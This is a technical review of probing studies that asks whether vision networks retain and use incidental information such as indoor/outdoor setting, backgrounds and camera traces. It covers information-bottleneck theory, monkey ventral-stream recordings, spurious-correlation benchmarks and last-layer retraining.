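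Probe performance depended more on the variable the probe predicted than on the variable the network had learned to predict. For instance, a probe could tell a left eye from a right one using almost any of the networks. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the retinal task may have contributed little to some of this information.

### Is a scene more than its objects?

Separating the scene from its objects makes sense only if a scene is more than its objects. Evidence from the network trained on the Places scene labels suggests it may not be much more. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* took pictures that this network classified correctly and removed labelled regions one at a time, always choosing the region that mattered least to the correct scene's score, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom pictures, but a wall remained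 in only 28%.

Online workers also described what individual units responded to. Many units in the last pooling layer responded to one kind of object, such as lamps or buildings, although the training labels named only scenes. The number of units for each kind of object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for recognising a scene, and at 0.54 with how common it was. If a network recognises bedrooms by their beds, a probe that reads the bed is also reading what the network has learned about the scene.

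The bedroom test was bound to find objects, however, because the researchers removed only labelled objects and regions. Also, 115 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer didn't detect objects. The researchers say that these units may reflect incomplete learning or may describe the scene by its textures or parts, so the researchers can't rule out other representations alongside the objects.

Some measurements distinguish scenes without using the identity of any object. Greene described each picture by six numbers, including how many labelled regions it had, how large they were and how high in the picture they lay. Indoor pictures had 23 regions on average and outdoor ones 11. Using these numbers, a linear classifier correctly identified 76.5% of indoor, 63.4% of urban and 91% of natural scenes, compared with a third by guessing. Xiao and colleagues also separated indoor from outdoor scenes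 well using a rough map of ground, sky and upright surfaces.

Research on human vision supports both views. Wiesmann and Võ note that most theories emphasise either objects or overall layout, but usually allow for both. They doubt that layout is enough, because models based on it do much worse at naming indoor scenes, which tend to share a layout and differ in their furniture. That shared layout does help separate indoor from outdoor scenes, however, because it distinguishes kitchens and offices from beaches. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports one pathway in the brain specialised for scene layout and surroundings, and another for animate and social content. This supports treating scenes separately from people and animals, but doesn't show whether inanimate objects such as furniture should be treated separately too.

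The answer also depends on what counts as an object. Greene's list includes sky, walls and ceilings, and her classifier got indoor versus outdoor wrong on at most 2% of pictures. By the bound from error rates, knowing all the listed objects in a picture leaves at most h(0.02) = 0.14 bit of uncertainty about whether it is indoor or outdoor, so a layer could add no more than that, however well it encoded the layout of the room. Conditioning on every visible object therefore leaves almost nothing to measure. For an object-trained network, it is more useful to condition on the target label alone and test whether the layer holds any further information about the setting, be it from wallpaper, daylight or a second object in the background.

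## Do networks discard what their task does not need?

Object classifiers are trained only to name the object, but experiments have found that their later layers lose at most part of the other information about the picture. In networks trained on simple artificial images, training makes incidental factors harder to read but doesn't remove them. In other studies, which used more complex pictures, some incidental factors are easier to read from late layers than from early ones.

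### The information bottleneck

The expectation of loss has a precise form in the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. Let X be the picture, Y the target label and Z the activations of a layer. The best Z is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where β sets how much a bit of information about the label is worth. The first term penalises a layer for everything it keeps about the picture, and the second rewards it for what it keeps about the label.

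Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training moves a network towards this optimum, although the training loss has no term for compression. They trained a small fully connected network on an invented two-class problem and plotted each layer as a point, with I(X;Z) on one axis and I(Z;Y) on the other. The points moved in two phases. The error first fell quickly. Once it was small, the weight updates no longer moved steadily towards lower error but became mostly random, and each layer lost information about the input during this slower phase. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) restates the claim and adds that the layers end up very close to the theoretical optimum.

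The theory predicts that if every picture has one correct label, a perfectly compressed layer holds only that label. A factor unrelated to the label would then have no mutual information with the layer, and every probe for it would score at chance. Indoor versus outdoor is a poor test, because a layer that kept only the object label would still hold some information about the scene. A clean test needs factors that vary independently of the label.

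### The objection to measured compression

Saxe and colleagues disputed the account in 2018. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) summarises their objections. First, the compression phase is not clearly visible when the network uses ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Second, with roughly Gaussian inputs and random labels, compression happens at the same time as fitting, not after it. Third, mutual information between continuous quantities is generally ill-defined, so it isn't clear what the plots measure.

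Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 1,024 equally common pictures and each one produces different activations. The activations then always identify the picture, so I(X;Z) is log₂ 1024 = 10 bits at every layer and throughout training. To get a value that changes, the experimenter has to round the activations into bins and measure the information in the rounded values.

Rounding makes the measured information depend on the type of unit. Suppose four inputs, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, are equally common, and a unit computes tanh(wx), a function that levels off at 1. With w = 0.5, its outputs are 0.24, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.76. These fall into four different bins of width 0.1, so the rounded output holds 2 bits. If training raises w to 4, the outputs all lie between 0.96 and 1 and fall into one bin, so the measured information is zero. A ReLU unit with w = 4 outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8, so its rounded output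 still holds 2 bits. Without rounding, the outputs distinguish all four inputs in every case.

The rounded measurement describes how crowded the activations are, not whether the network has discarded anything. It still has some meaning, because the differences that rounding removes would disappear anyway if the activations were even slightly noisy. Compression also isn't necessary for good classification. The reversible network of Jacobsen and colleagues keeps every detail of the picture until its final step and classifies about as well as a ResNet.

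Probing avoids much of this dispute because each probe tests for a single factor. An above-chance score for a factor unrelated to the label proves that compression was incomplete, although a falling score doesn't prove that information is gone.

### Position, size and pose in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. It runs from V1, which receives visual input first, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). IT responds to objects despite changes in their position and size, so one might expect it to discard those properties.

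To test this in macaque monkeys, researchers made 5,760 images from 64 three-dimensional models in eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. They randomly varied each object's position, size and pose and pasted it onto a randomly chosen photograph, so that the background was unrelated to the category. Then they recorded from about 300 sites in V4 and IT and trained linear classifiers and regressions on the responses. To compare how well each area separated pairs of images, they used the same number of sites (126) from each.

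All the properties they measured were easier to read from IT than from the earlier areas, even position, which one would expect to be most explicit near the start of the pathway. The same pattern appeared in a neural network trained to categorise objects. Its top hidden layer gave the best score on every task, both for naming the category and for estimating position, size or pose.

In a cluttered photograph, the early responses are mostly to edges, many of which belong to the background, so it isn't easy to locate a chair from a linear readout of them. Separating the chair from the clutter helps to locate it as well as to name it, and might also help to estimate its distance from the camera. *Representation of Object Depth with the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* reports that activations of VGG-16 predicted the depth of the object in 465 COCO photographs with a correlation of 0.77, and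 that the object's size in the picture didn't fully account for this correlation.

With simpler pictures, incidental information persists in later visual areas but doesn't increase. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026) showed two monkeys full-screen stripes tilted left or right. They trained classifiers on brain scans to tell the two tilts apart, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about 66% in V1 for both monkeys, and still 59.9% and 59.4% in TE, the last area of the pathway. A full screen of stripes has no clutter to remove, so later processing has little to add. However, accuracies from scans are hard to compare between areas, since they also depend on each area's size and how its cells are arranged.

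### Shape, texture and colour before and after training

Showing how training affected a factor at a given layer requires measuring that layer at different points in training, because comparing early and late layers of a trained network can't show this. The researchers who made the 5,760 images took some measurements of this kind for the top hidden layer of their network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) based their whole study on comparing trained networks with untrained ones, using pictures in which they controlled every factor. They asked whether a network learns to recognise shape, for example, by making shape easier to read, by making everything else harder to read, or both.

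The experiments used two sets of generated images. Each image in the first set showed a large letter built from small copies of a different letter, a design that psychologists use to separate overall shape from local texture. With 26 letters in each role and five positions, this gave 3,250 images, excluding those where both letters were the same. The second set combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination at random positions and rotations. In the main experiment, each network trained on 3,430 of these images, using seven values of each factor. The factors varied independently, so an image's colour did not help predict its shape.

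Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one factor, then froze the network and fitted linear probes to its upper layers to predict each factor. For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. This slightly inflates the scores, but they did the same for untrained networks.

Untrained networks already contained much decodable information. Probes read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from an untrained ResNet-50. Accuracy was lower for shape and lowest for texture, but all three were well above the chance level of 14.3%. On the letter images, where chance was 4.3%, probes on the same AlexNet layer got more than 60% for both shape and texture, while those on ResNet-50 got about 25%. In AlexNet the scores fell through the fully connected layers,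 so a factor can become harder to decode with depth even without training.

Training raised the score for the target factor wherever it wasn't already perfect, and lowered the scores for the other factors. For example, texture was harder to decode from a network trained on shape than from the same network before training. But those lower scores stayed above chance in both architectures. In AlexNet they were highest at the last convolutional layer and fell in later layers, as they had before training.

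The results contradict perfect compression, which would have removed the incidental factors because they were unrelated to the label. They also contradict the idea that a network merely ignores what it doesn't need, because ignoring a factor would leave its probe score unchanged. Hermann and Lampinen call the effect partial suppression. As further evidence of suppression, they cite earlier work on catastrophic interference, in which training a network on a new task damages its performance on an old one.

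Networks kept some of their initial structure despite this suppression. Hermann and Lampinen also measured how much the activations differed for each pair of images, and correlated these differences between networks. By this measure, two networks trained on different tasks were less similar to each other than either was to an untrained network.

### When several factors predict the label

In photographs, incidental factors usually correlate with the label. Hermann and Lampinen therefore made versions of their coloured shapes in which two factors predicted the label equally well. For example, every triangle was red and every square was blue. They trained networks on these images, then fitted the probes to images in which the factors again varied independently, so that a probe couldn't identify shape from colour.

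When two factors both predicted the label, one was always much more decodable than the other after training. With colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape considerably less so. With shape and texture, shape was more decodable. The order was the same as in the untrained networks, and was the same for both architectures. In some layers the less decodable factor was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

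They also varied the strength of the correlation. In these networks one factor always determined the label, while a second matched it with a probability between 0.1, which meant no correlation, and 0.9. At 0.5, for example, half of the triangles would be red and the rest would have random colours. The probe score for the second factor stayed at or below the untrained baseline across most of the range, and rose slightly above it only at 0.9.

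This result is directly relevant to indoor versus outdoor, which is correlated with the object label in much the same way. A probe can therefore guess the scene from the object, but that doesn't mean training on objects made the surroundings themselves easier to read. If the network can identify a zebra by its stripes, it may gain little from the grass. But indoor versus outdoor is quite easy to read from simple measurements of a picture, and the networks in these experiments tended to favor the easy factors.

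A last experiment, which used strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images, shows most clearly how far ease can outweigh reliability. The first 16 digits carried a factor that a linear classifier could extract. The other 16 carried a harder one, the exclusive-or of two digits, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on 256 strings and varied how often the easy factor agreed with the label. When it agreed 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the more reliable hard factor.

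The easy factor remained fairly decodable even when it was unrelated to the label, but the hard factor was reliably decodable only when the network relied on it. A probe with a hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples, did little better than a linear one, so the hard factor probably hadn't just moved into a slightly more complicated form. A single input digit could still be read with about 80% accuracy, even from the group that didn't matter to the task. The network had kept some of the raw digits but hadn't computed their combination when training didn't reward it.

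### Models that answer questions about pictures

Hermann and Lampinen's networks each had one narrow task. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models with a very broad task. These models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B, combine an image network with a language model. The researchers showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether the picture contained a particular object, so nearly everything else in the picture was irrelevant to the answer.

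Some pictures came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. The researchers asked about one object and probed for properties of the others, such as whether any was red or made of metal. The rest were COCO photographs. For these, the researchers asked about something other than people and probed for whether a person was present. They put all the queries about a picture in the same data split, so the probes were never trained on a test picture.

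They took three kinds of measurement at the point where the model produces its answer. The first was the hidden states, which are the activations of each layer, and they reported the best layer. The second was the logits, the scores the model gives every word or word fragment it could output next. The two highest logits here belong to "yes" and "no". The third was the trajectory of those two logits through the model, which they obtained with a tuned lens, a fitted conversion that estimates the final logits from each layer's hidden state. The trajectory has two numbers per layer, 66 to 82 in all, so they also took the same number of final logits for comparison. The table gives the range over the three models for linear probes.

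| What the probe received | Person in a COCO photograph | Properties of other objects in CLEVR | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden states, best layer | 93–94% | 56–87% | 0.60–0.73 |
| Trajectory of the two highest logits | 69–75% | 50–69% | 1.13–1.32 |
| 66 to 82 highest logits | 73–84% | 50–70% | 1.17–1.27 |
| Two highest logits | 50% | 50% | 1.78 |

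Fedzechkina and colleagues write that the background properties can be read from the hidden states "with near-ceiling accuracy". That fits the presence of a person, but not the CLEVR properties, some of which the probe predicts barely better than the baseline. The low scores don't show that the models discarded those properties. In a scene with many objects, at least one is usually large and at least one small, so the probe has few examples of the rarer answer to learn from.

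The figure for people has a different weakness. A picture is more likely to contain a person when the question is about a skateboard than when it is about a zebra, and the hidden state also reflects the question. Predicting whether a person is present from the name of the queried object alone would show how much of the 94% this explains. The probe on the two highest logits scored 50%, so at least the final choice between "yes" and "no" did not reveal whether a person was present.

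A few logits contain much less information about the picture than the hidden states do. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden state, and a model has tens of thousands of them, so together they can preserve almost everything in that state, but two alone can't. Those two retained mostly information relevant to the answer. For instance, they gave some information about how much noise the researchers had added to the picture, which was relevant because noise pushed the models towards answering "no". The computation therefore resembles an information bottleneck at its very end. But the probes worked best on the middle layers and usually about as well on the last layer, so the hidden states had compressed little by then.

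### What could explain the different results

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the experiments made different comparisons. For example, a probe for position might score 30% at an early layer of a trained network and 60% at a late layer, but 70% at the late layer of the untrained network. Position would then be easier to read at later layers but harder to read after training. The monkey experiments measured change with depth, and Hermann and Lampinen measured change with training. Fedzechkina and colleagues instead compared hidden states with outputs, without an untrained baseline, so their results show that incidental information survives in these models but not whether training increased or reduced it.

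How much information a network seems to discard also depends on how the information is measured. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* measured how similar the human brain's responses were to different pairs of pictures. By this measure, shape information fell from 18% in V1 to 10% in the front part of the ventral stream, while category information rose from −6% to 40%. Such a measure depends on how large the differences due to shape are relative to other differences, but a probe can pick out a small difference if it lies along a direction of its own.

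A network could become much less sensitive to whether a scene is indoor or outdoor and still hold that information in a form a linear probe can read. Suppose the activations along one direction average +b for outdoor pictures and −b for indoor ones, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A linear probe that uses only this direction is right with probability Φ(b/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If b = 2σ, that is 98%. Halving b cuts the variance due to the scene by three quarters but lowers the probe's accuracy to 84%, and halving b again lowers it to 69%.

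*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* found something like this along the ventral stream of macaques. Responses in later areas were more invariant to object category and position, meaning that changes in either affected them less. They were also more factorized, meaning that variation due to one property lay at right angles to variation due to others. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* explains why this arrangement makes discarding unnecessary. If the rest of the brain reads a property with something close to a linear classifier, variation at right angles to the classifier's weights doesn't affect its output.

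The same reasoning applies to the final layer of an image classifier, and it suggests that the number of classes matters. For activations h, weights W and output probabilities p, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

Wᵀ(p − y),

where y is one for the correct label and zero elsewhere. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so with K classes these gradients span at most K − 1 directions. ResNet-50 has 2048 pooled activations. With seven classes, the loss directly rewards changes along no more than six directions, and with the 1000 ImageNet categories along no more than 999. It has no direct reason to preserve a factor that lies along the remaining directions, or to remove it. But training also changes the shared filters in earlier layers, which can damage the factor as a side effect, and Hermann and Lampinen used weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help to reduce the loss.

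So a network with only seven classes might lose more than one with 1000, which needs many properties of the picture to tell its categories apart. This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied only the number of classes. Hermann and Lampinen found suppression with both 23 classes of letters and seven classes of coloured shapes, but the images also differed. They also reduced AlexNet's fully connected layers to 95 and 29 units, and whether this affected suppression remains an open question. The narrow layers can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 suppressed incidental factors without them.

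Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that residual connections, shortcuts that ResNet-50 also has, help models retain information. A block with such a shortcut preserves its input unless the block's own computation cancels it. Hermann and Lampinen's results limit this explanation, since ResNet-50 still suppressed the incidental factors. Residual connections might weaken that suppression, but showing this would require comparing the same network with and without them.

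The effect of picture type has been tested a little more. The rise in position, size and pose information was found with objects in front of cluttered photographs, while Karami and colleagues found no consistent rise for plain stripes. This fits the idea that later stages help mainly by separating objects from clutter, but the two studies also measured different properties and recorded brain activity in different ways. Hermann and Lampinen's pictures had no clutter either, and colour scores were already perfect in an untrained network, so training could not raise them.

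Fedzechkina and colleagues also point to the breadth of the task. A model that must answer any question about a picture can't know in advance which details it will need, and a second question about the same picture may follow. The single question in their experiment was only a prompt, so nothing had trained the models to discard what that question didn't require. This may well be the most important difference from Hermann and Lampinen's networks, but the study didn't test it. One could test it by training copies of one architecture on the same photographs, some to answer a single question and others to answer many, and applying an indoor–outdoor probe throughout training, starting with the random initial weights. Varying the number of object categories in the same way would show whether an ImageNet classifier keeps scene information because it has so many objects to distinguish.

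## Does the network use what the probe can read?

A network may not use information that a probe can read from it. In experiments on images, factors that are easier to read usually have more influence on the network, but not always. Tests that swap image backgrounds show that object classifiers use some information about the setting, but none of these tests compares the effect with the score of an indoor–outdoor probe.

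### How a readable factor can have no effect

A linear probe can use any direction that separates indoor activations from outdoor ones. The network's later layers have their own weights, which were trained for another purpose, so they may not use that direction.

A hypothetical classifier for cats and dogs has only two activations in its last hidden layer. The first, h₁, is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The second, h₂, is +1 for an outdoor scene and −1 for an indoor one. The final layer combines them into a score and outputs "dog" if the score is positive. The table compares three possible final layers.

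| Final score | Cat indoors | Cat outdoors | Dog indoors | Dog outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| h₁ + 0.5h₂ | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| h₁ + 1.5h₂ | −2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

An indoor–outdoor probe reading h₂ is always right in all three cases, but the scene has no effect on the first score. The scene changes the second score but never the classifier's answer, so accuracy alone would not reveal its influence. With the third score, the classifier mistakes outdoor cats for dogs and indoor dogs for cats.

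More generally, suppose that moving the same animals outdoors shifts their average activations by δ, and that the final layer has weights u. The average score then changes by u · δ. A probe can tell indoors from outdoors only if δ is large compared with the scatter of the activations along some direction, which doesn't depend on u.

Real classifiers can hold a lot of information they don't use. At most 999 of the 2,048 independent directions in ResNet-50's pooled activations can affect its output, so at least 1,049 can't. Earlier layers can hold unused information too, but inspecting a weight matrix isn't enough to find it, because non-linear steps follow those layers.

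A network can also use a factor that a linear probe cannot read. If a layer holds the factor only as an exclusive-or, the probe misses it, but the next layer can still compute and use it.

### Properties that could not have helped

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. Each network received two sentences and classified the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. To make tense useless, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of unfiltered pairs.

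The probe, which had a hidden layer of 200 units, then predicted the property for new sentences. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the scores for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results.

| Training of the network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made word vectors, property varies | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Ready-made word vectors, property fixed | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
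| Random word vectors at the start, property varies | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random word vectors at the start, property fixed | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from word vectors that had been trained separately on large amounts of text. Some of the information that remained without these vectors may come from the network's architecture, and probing an untrained network would test this.

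So a network can hold a property that its training task gave it no reason to compute. But these results don't prove that the network ignores the property. Training only on past-tense sentences never penalizes a network for letting tense affect its answers, so a present-tense sentence might still change them.

A second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues deals with this better. The network had to tell whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. Relying on the c would have caused more mistakes, so training discouraged it. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. With a smaller internal vector, the network did the task about as well, but the c became harder to detect. This suggests that spare capacity is one reason useless information survives.

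### What image encoders retain about the camera

Comparing readability with influence requires measuring both for the same factor in the same network. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) reports both measurements for traces of the camera and of image processing. These factors suit the comparison because a researcher can change them without changing what the picture shows.

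The study covers 47 frozen encoders, some trained on ImageNet labels, some without labels (such as DINOv2) and some on pictures with captions (such as CLIP and SigLIP). For the processing tests, the researchers re-saved each picture at one of six JPEG compression settings, or sharpened or resized it by one of three amounts. They chose the setting at random, so it was unrelated to the object in the picture. People often can't see the difference between settings, but a linear probe on the best caption-trained encoders identified the setting with more than 80% accuracy for each type of processing. Guessing would get 17% for compression and 33% for sharpening or resizing.

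Researchers can't randomly assign a camera to a photograph that has already been taken. They therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their recorded camera settings, and used different photographers for the training and test sets. To remove clues from the subject, they blanked out the central 95% of each picture. If that figure refers to area, only a border less than three pixels wide remains of a 224-pixel picture. The encoders could not recognise ImageNet objects from so little, but a probe could still predict which of nine companies made the camera, with accuracy above 20% for every caption-trained encoder and above 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

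But even a thin border might reveal the setting. It could show blue sky or yellow lamplight, and cameras usually need a longer exposure or a more sensitive sensor indoors. The study's probes for exposure and sensor sensitivity may therefore be partly detecting whether a scene is indoors or outdoors.

To measure the influence of compression, Ramos and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on the activations in two extreme conditions. In the first, only training pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture. In the second, only training pictures of the other classes did. If compression didn't affect the distances between pictures, accuracy would be the same in both conditions.

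Traces of image processing affected classification for many encoders. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and the caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive. Probes on the best encoders could tell well above chance which formula had been used to compute new pixels during resizing, but the formula mostly had an insignificant effect on the classifier. Traces can badly mislead the classifier when they go with the wrong class, but they may do little harm otherwise. When compression varied at random across the training pictures, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all were compressed identically.

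To test the effect of camera type, the researchers took 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner among others. Every encoder did worse when the other photographs came from the same type of camera as the first, and accuracy could fall from almost perfect to below 85%. The subject can't explain this drop, because both photographs in a pair show the same scene.

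Nearest-neighbour tests give only limited evidence of use, because distance counts a difference along any direction according to its size, while a trained final layer can give that direction zero weight. The results therefore show that camera traces can affect distance-based recognition, but not that they affect every classifier built on these encoders.

### Setting the correlation by hand

In *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers then tested where the sensitivity comes from. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet category and trained ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered pictures. Each picture got its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. Compression therefore gave no information about the object at p = 0%, while every picture in a category had the same setting at p = 100%.

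A linear probe for compression scored close to chance at p = 0 and better as p rose. Interference, which Stojnić and colleagues define as the difference in accuracy between the two extreme nearest-neighbour conditions, also rose. Strong correlations lowered object accuracy on ordinary test pictures but raised it on test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set, as one would expect if compression had become part of how the activations identify objects. The experimenters set the correlation themselves, so it must have caused these changes.

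In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, compression became easier for probes to read up to the third of five blocks and harder after that. When compression was strongly correlated with the label, it kept getting easier to read, which suggests that the later layers preserved traces of compression when these helped to predict the label.

The researchers also tried two ways of making ResNet-50 less sensitive. They trained it on pictures with random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. Separately, they added a linear layer to the finished network and trained it to make compression hard to read. In the table, the probe columns give accuracy, and the interference columns give percentage points. Guessing would score 16.7% for compression and 11.1% for the maker.

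| ResNet-50 | Compression probe | Compression interference | Maker probe | Camera interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.3% | 2.7 | 23.8% | 3.5 |
| Altered training pictures | 30.7% | 1.4 | 21.4% | 1.6 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 19.4% | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 18.9% | 1.6 |

Both methods reduced readability and interference. The added layer made the camera's maker harder to read than the altered pictures did, but left more interference from the camera. This reversal is only suggestive, because the differences are small and the probe predicts the maker while the interference test compares smartphones with older cameras. The compression figures in the last row are clearer, since the probe still beats guessing by eight points but compression changes object accuracy by only 0.3.

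The measures also gave different results in an experiment on natural correlations. About 40 million pictures in LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, include a record of the camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of these pictures into 6,238 topics and found that the topics correlated with the settings. For instance, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. They built three training sets of 6.4 million pictures, one with the natural correlation, one with a stronger correlation and one with a weaker correlation, and trained a ResNet-50 on each to match pictures with captions.

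Interference was consistently higher after training on the strong correlation and tended to be lower after training on the weak one. The probe scores showed no clear order, and the researchers call them "less conclusive". One possible reason is that probes for camera settings often score so close to chance that real differences are hard to detect. Another is that the two tests respond to different properties of the activations. Suppose training doubles both the gap between smartphones and older cameras along one direction and the noise around it. A probe using that direction does as well as before, but the camera difference now adds twice as much to the distance between two pictures along that direction, so it can interfere more with finding the right neighbour.

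Stojnić and colleagues treat interference as the key sign of sensitivity. Interference is the better test of whether the traces affect recognition, but a probe is still needed to find traces that currently have no effect.

### Cats indoors and dogs outdoors

For indoor and outdoor scenes, the closest evidence on whether networks use this information comes from tests without probes. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) sorted photographs by the main object's surroundings and trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs. Most of the 1,700 training pictures showed cats indoors or dogs outdoors. They varied the share of exceptions (outdoor cats and indoor dogs) and tested every classifier on the same 576 pictures, half of which were exceptions. The table shows the results for ordinary training.

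| Exceptions in training | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

The scores are consistent with four groups of 144 test pictures each. If so, the first drop in the last column is a difference of two pictures and could easily be chance. The second is a difference of 20 pictures, or about 2.5 standard errors if the two scores were independent, and is probably real.

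It is less certain that the classifier used the setting as a cue. With 1% exceptions, the training set held only 17, so the classifier also had little chance to learn what a cat looks like in sunlight or a dog in lamplight. However, the software Liang and Zou used automatically showed rare groups more often during training, which may have made the drop smaller. They also tried four training methods designed to cope with such shifts, but none solved the problem. At 1% exceptions, their worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.8% to 62.5%.

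Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. The test pictures all showed dogs with shelves, and the training cats were always on sofas and beds. When the training dogs appeared with cabinets and beds, the classifier got 84.4% of the test dogs right. With the same number of training pictures, but with the dogs beside boats and surfboards, it got only 24.0%. A classifier that had learned too little about dogs might be right about half the time, but this one called three quarters of them cats. It was probably responding to something the shelf pictures shared with the cat pictures, and indoor surroundings are the obvious candidate. The dogs' posture and their size in the picture could also have contributed.

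Researchers still use these pictures, but not always for the same test. *HSFM* (2026) trains on cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, then tests on both animals with shelves. Scores for that version can't be compared with those in the table.

Liang and Zou didn't probe their classifiers for indoor versus outdoor. Probing them at each share of exceptions would show whether the setting also became easier to read from the network, or whether the classifiers only relied more on information they already contained.

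### Objects on swapped backgrounds

One can also keep the object and replace its background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and musical instruments. They cut out the main object and pasted it onto the background of another picture, either from the same class or from a class chosen at random.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% with a background from the same class, and 76.3% with one from a random class. Cutting and pasting alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and the mismatch between object and background lowered it by another six. Without the same-class control, a reader could attribute the whole 20-point drop to the mismatch.

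A mismatch lowered accuracy by 6.0 to 13.6 points in five networks trained on ImageNet, and by 12.6 to 22.0 points in five trained on only the nine broad classes. The researchers suspected that finer categories make a network rely more on the object's details. But splitting the nine classes into 144 reduced the drop by only 2.3 points, and adding training pictures barely helped, so the difference between the two groups remains largely unexplained.

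They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would make this mistake on ordinary photographs.

In this study too, networks that extracted more from the background did not necessarily rely on it more. Among the ImageNet-trained networks, the least accurate classified 15.7% of images correctly from backgrounds alone and lost 13.6 points of accuracy when the background did not match the object. The most accurate classified 20.6% correctly from backgrounds alone but lost only 7.8 points. More accurate networks tended to extract more from the background but depend on it less when the object was present.

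The nine classes are not well suited to testing indoor versus outdoor. Most of them, such as birds, reptiles and vehicles, usually appear outdoors, so a random swap will often put the object in another outdoor scene. A swap also changes colours, textures and any other objects in view. A more direct test would paste the same objects into kitchens and gardens of similar colour and brightness, and compare the loss in accuracy with an indoor–outdoor probe's score.

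### One set of features, two final layers

Whether a probe can read information from a network doesn't determine whether the network uses it. The strongest evidence for this comes from changing only the network's last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting land birds and water birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, the background matches the bird 95% of the time.

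A ResNet-50 was trained, starting from ImageNet weights, to name the type of bird in a picture. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On a plain grey background, its accuracy for the worse of the two types of bird was 93.7%. When the background matched the type of bird in every training picture, these figures were 38.4% and 94% respectively. So the network had learned to recognise the birds well, even though a conflicting background often led it to the wrong answer.

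Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the final layer, froze the earlier layers and fitted a new final layer to a small set of pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Overall accuracy, weighted to match the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue in that set.

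The two networks produce the same activations in the last hidden layer, so any probe for land versus water would get the same score on both. But one network depends on the background far more than the other. In terms of the cat and dog example, the new weights u reduced the background's effect, u · δ, without changing δ. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for the whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so this simple account fits their network fairly well.

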